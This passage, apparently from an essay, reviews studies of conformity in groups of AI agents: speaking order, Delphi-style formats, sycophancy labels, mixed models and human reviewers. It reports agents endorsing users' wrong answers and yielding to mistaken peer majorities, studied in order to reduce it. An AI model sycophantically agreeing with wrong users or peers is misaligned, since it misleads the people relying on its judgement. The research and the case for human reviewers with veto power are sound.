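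Staged dissent may still be useful to people. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complex planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan built on opposing assumptions. The groups with an advocate produced better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups but took longer to plan. This result compares the two methods with each other, so it doesn't show whether either works better than no staged dissent.

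Neither experiment on models tests Nemeth's point. Nothing in the prompts indicated that the dissenting peer was playing a role, so it appeared to be just another peer with a wrong answer. The dissenter also gave no argument, although a devil's advocate's job is to argue. When Keshmirian and colleagues assigned pairs of agents to reason from opposing moral theories, the pairs did become less accepting of harm, but the researchers didn't compare them with agents that disagreed without assigned roles.

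### Who speaks first

Janis wanted leaders to withhold their preferences because members tend to adopt them. Laboratory evidence supports him, since groups with directive leaders generally discussed fewer solutions. An AI agent has no rank unless the prompt gives it one, so the closest trial with agents instead varies how early the most capable agent speaks.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, teamed one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything said before, and then settled the team's answer by majority vote. Across ten combinations of models and four sets of exam-style questions, the stronger agent had much less influence when it spoke after the weaker ones, and the team was less accurate.

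If we treat the stronger agent as the leader, Janis's advice backfires here. By the time that agent speaks, its two peers may already agree on a wrong answer, which puts it in much the same situation as one of Asch's subjects. But Janis was worried about a leader whose opinion counts because of his position, whereas the stronger agent's opinion deserved to count because that agent was more often right.

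Telling the stronger agent to be less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved the team's accuracy. This helps only if developers know which agent is stronger. They can find out by testing the agents on questions with known answers, but on moral questions they would first have to decide whose judgement is better.

In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), three agents planned a trip together. When their preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than from the first, probably because later speakers already knew what the others wanted.

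The closest evidence on moral questions comes from *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). A Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debated topics such as abortion, climate change and gun violence in all six possible speaking orders. Early in the debate, all the agents leaned further right if the Republican had spoken first and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, it made little difference whether an opinionated or a neutral agent had opened, so speaking order may matter most when a group ends its debate early.

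### Answering before discussing

A group can keep early speakers from swaying later ones by having everyone answer before reading anyone else's answer. In Deutsch and Gerard's study of people, writing down a private judgement first cut errors by about three quarters, more than any other remedy in the study.

The Delphi method builds on the same idea. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, a coordinator sends back an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts revise their own over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on people and found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two.

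Multi-agent debate shares much of the Delphi method's structure, so its disappointing results compared with a simple vote are some evidence against using Delphi with agents. But debating agents usually see each other's full arguments, while a Delphi coordinator can leave out who said what and how many agreed.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested Delphi more directly in *Beyond Final Outcomes*. Five GPT-4o-mini agents discussed 40 short news reports in several formats. The researchers compared two versions of Delphi, one with only rounds and anonymous feedback and one that added the method's rules about how to contribute. They also tried brainwriting, in which agents pass their notes along instead of all reading everything. The overlap score, from 0 to 1, is higher when agents make the same claims and take the same view of them.

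| Format | Overlap between agents | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.371 | 13.5 |
| Delphi, structure only | 0.497 | 10.9 |
| Delphi, full rules | 0.275 | 14.9 |
| Brainwriting, full rules | 0.172 | 18.2 |

The bare Delphi structure made the agents more alike than free discussion did. Anonymity and separate answers evidently don't stop agents from converging if they all then read the same summary. The full rules preserved more variety, but Jiang and colleagues didn't measure whether the claims were true, so the result doesn't show that the rules made the agents more accurate. About nine in ten claims went beyond the original news report, and some of these may have been speculation.

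Agents can also judge independently after a discussion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges who had followed a debate gave their verdicts under four procedures. The procedure that forced them to agree was significantly less accurate than the other three. This is a good reason to collect separate votes instead of asking agents for a consensus, as Keshmirian and colleagues did with their moral dilemmas.

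### Labelling the peers who agree too easily

A group could also tell its agents which peers deserve less trust, without changing how they discuss. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Too Polite to Disagree* with six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. A user gave a wrong answer to an exam question, and each model labeled the answer correct or incorrect. Over several rounds, the models received each other's verdicts and could change their own. The majority verdict at the end became the group's decision.

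The researchers had already tested each model alone on other questions to measure how readily it endorsed a user's wrong answer. They turned the resulting scores into labels, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", and listed each peer's label in the prompt. They also explained there that peers with more sycophantic labels had more often backed a user who was wrong, and told the agents to use the labels when weighing their peers' answers.

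The labels raised the majority's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, and by 14 points in a follow-up on 15 new subjects. Accuracy rose and then levelled off during discussions with labels, whereas it fell during those without them. The labels also reduced the influence of Llama-3B, the model that improved most. The share of Llama-8B's changes of position that matched Llama-3B's previous position fell from 24% to 15%.

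However, the user was wrong every time, so anything that made the agents more suspicious of the user would have raised their accuracy. Kasprova and colleagues also tried random labels, which generally did less to stop agents from siding with the user, so suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain. If the user were right, which they never tested, an agent that discounts agreeable peers might reject the correct answer. That would be the same loss of receptivity that Hussain and Nielbo measured.

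The labels also rate how readily a model agrees with users, not with other agents, and Kumarappan and Mujoo found that the two tendencies can differ a lot within one model. Still, the method has an advantage for moral questions, because researchers don't need to know which view is right to measure how often a model drops its own view when a user disagrees.

Kasprova and colleagues included questions on business ethics, and the follow-up included questions on moral scenarios and philosophy. But these were exam questions with official answers, and the follow-up used only 15 from each subject.

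### Errors that every member shares

Most of these remedies change how much weight a group gives to views its members already hold. Having members answer separately, changing the speaking order, adding trust labels and telling members to stand firm can all protect a correct minority. But if every member makes the same moral mistake, there is no such minority, and someone has to introduce a view that nobody in the group holds.

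A devil's advocate can argue against the group's view without knowing whether it is wrong. In the discussion about the parent and the two children, an advocate would have had to look for reasons to lower the rating. But an advocate will attack a sound consensus as hard as a mistaken one, and the other members still have to recognise a good objection. If the advocate is a copy of the same model as the other members, it may also miss the objection that matters.

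Disagreement among people can help even when nobody starts out right. In hidden-profile experiments, where each member knows some facts the others don't, groups whose members first preferred different wrong options found the best option more often than groups whose members all preferred the same wrong one. Their disagreement gave them a reason to keep talking, and they shared the missing facts as they did. People who all make the same moral mistake have no such reason to keep talking, and they may not be missing any facts.

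Adding a different model can give a group a new perspective if that model's training has left it with different blind spots. In Okawa's experiments, mixing models weakened the biased consensus. In Keshmirian and colleagues' study, pairs of different models became less accepting of harm, while pairs of copies became more accepting. Models from different companies still share many of their mistakes, so a second model provides only a partly independent check.

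The table shows which remedies could expose an error that all members share, and what trials with agents have found on moral or political questions.

| Remedy | Could it bring in a view no member holds? | Evidence from agents on moral or political questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to stand firm | No | Kim and Flanigan's models followed misleading and helpful notes less |
| Reasoning first | Sometimes, if it exposes an inconsistency | Kim and Flanigan's models gave in more |
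| Devil's advocate | Yes | Less conformity on opinion questions in Zhu and colleagues' test |
| Changing who speaks first | No | Early effect on political attitudes that mostly faded |
| Separate answers before discussion | No | No direct comparison |
| Labels for agreeable peers | No | Exam questions only |
| A different model | Yes, if it doesn't share the error | Less acceptance of harm in pairs of different models, but more in pairs of different sizes |
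| A person from outside | Yes, if they don't share the error | No direct comparison |

None of the trials in the last column shows a group discovering that a moral view all its members held was wrong. They measure whether members changed their judgements, and members can change them in either direction for bad reasons.

A person from outside the group is the most obvious source of a view that the agents lack, and Janis advised bringing in outside experts for the same reason. But people can share a moral mistake with the models, which learned from human writing. The person also needs to do more than state an opinion. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, a lone human with the right answer did not make models any less likely to follow six AI participants who were wrong. Milgram's two peers had more effect, but they refused to take part. A human reviewer would probably need the power to stop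 the decision, because agents that all agree could outvote a single dissenter.
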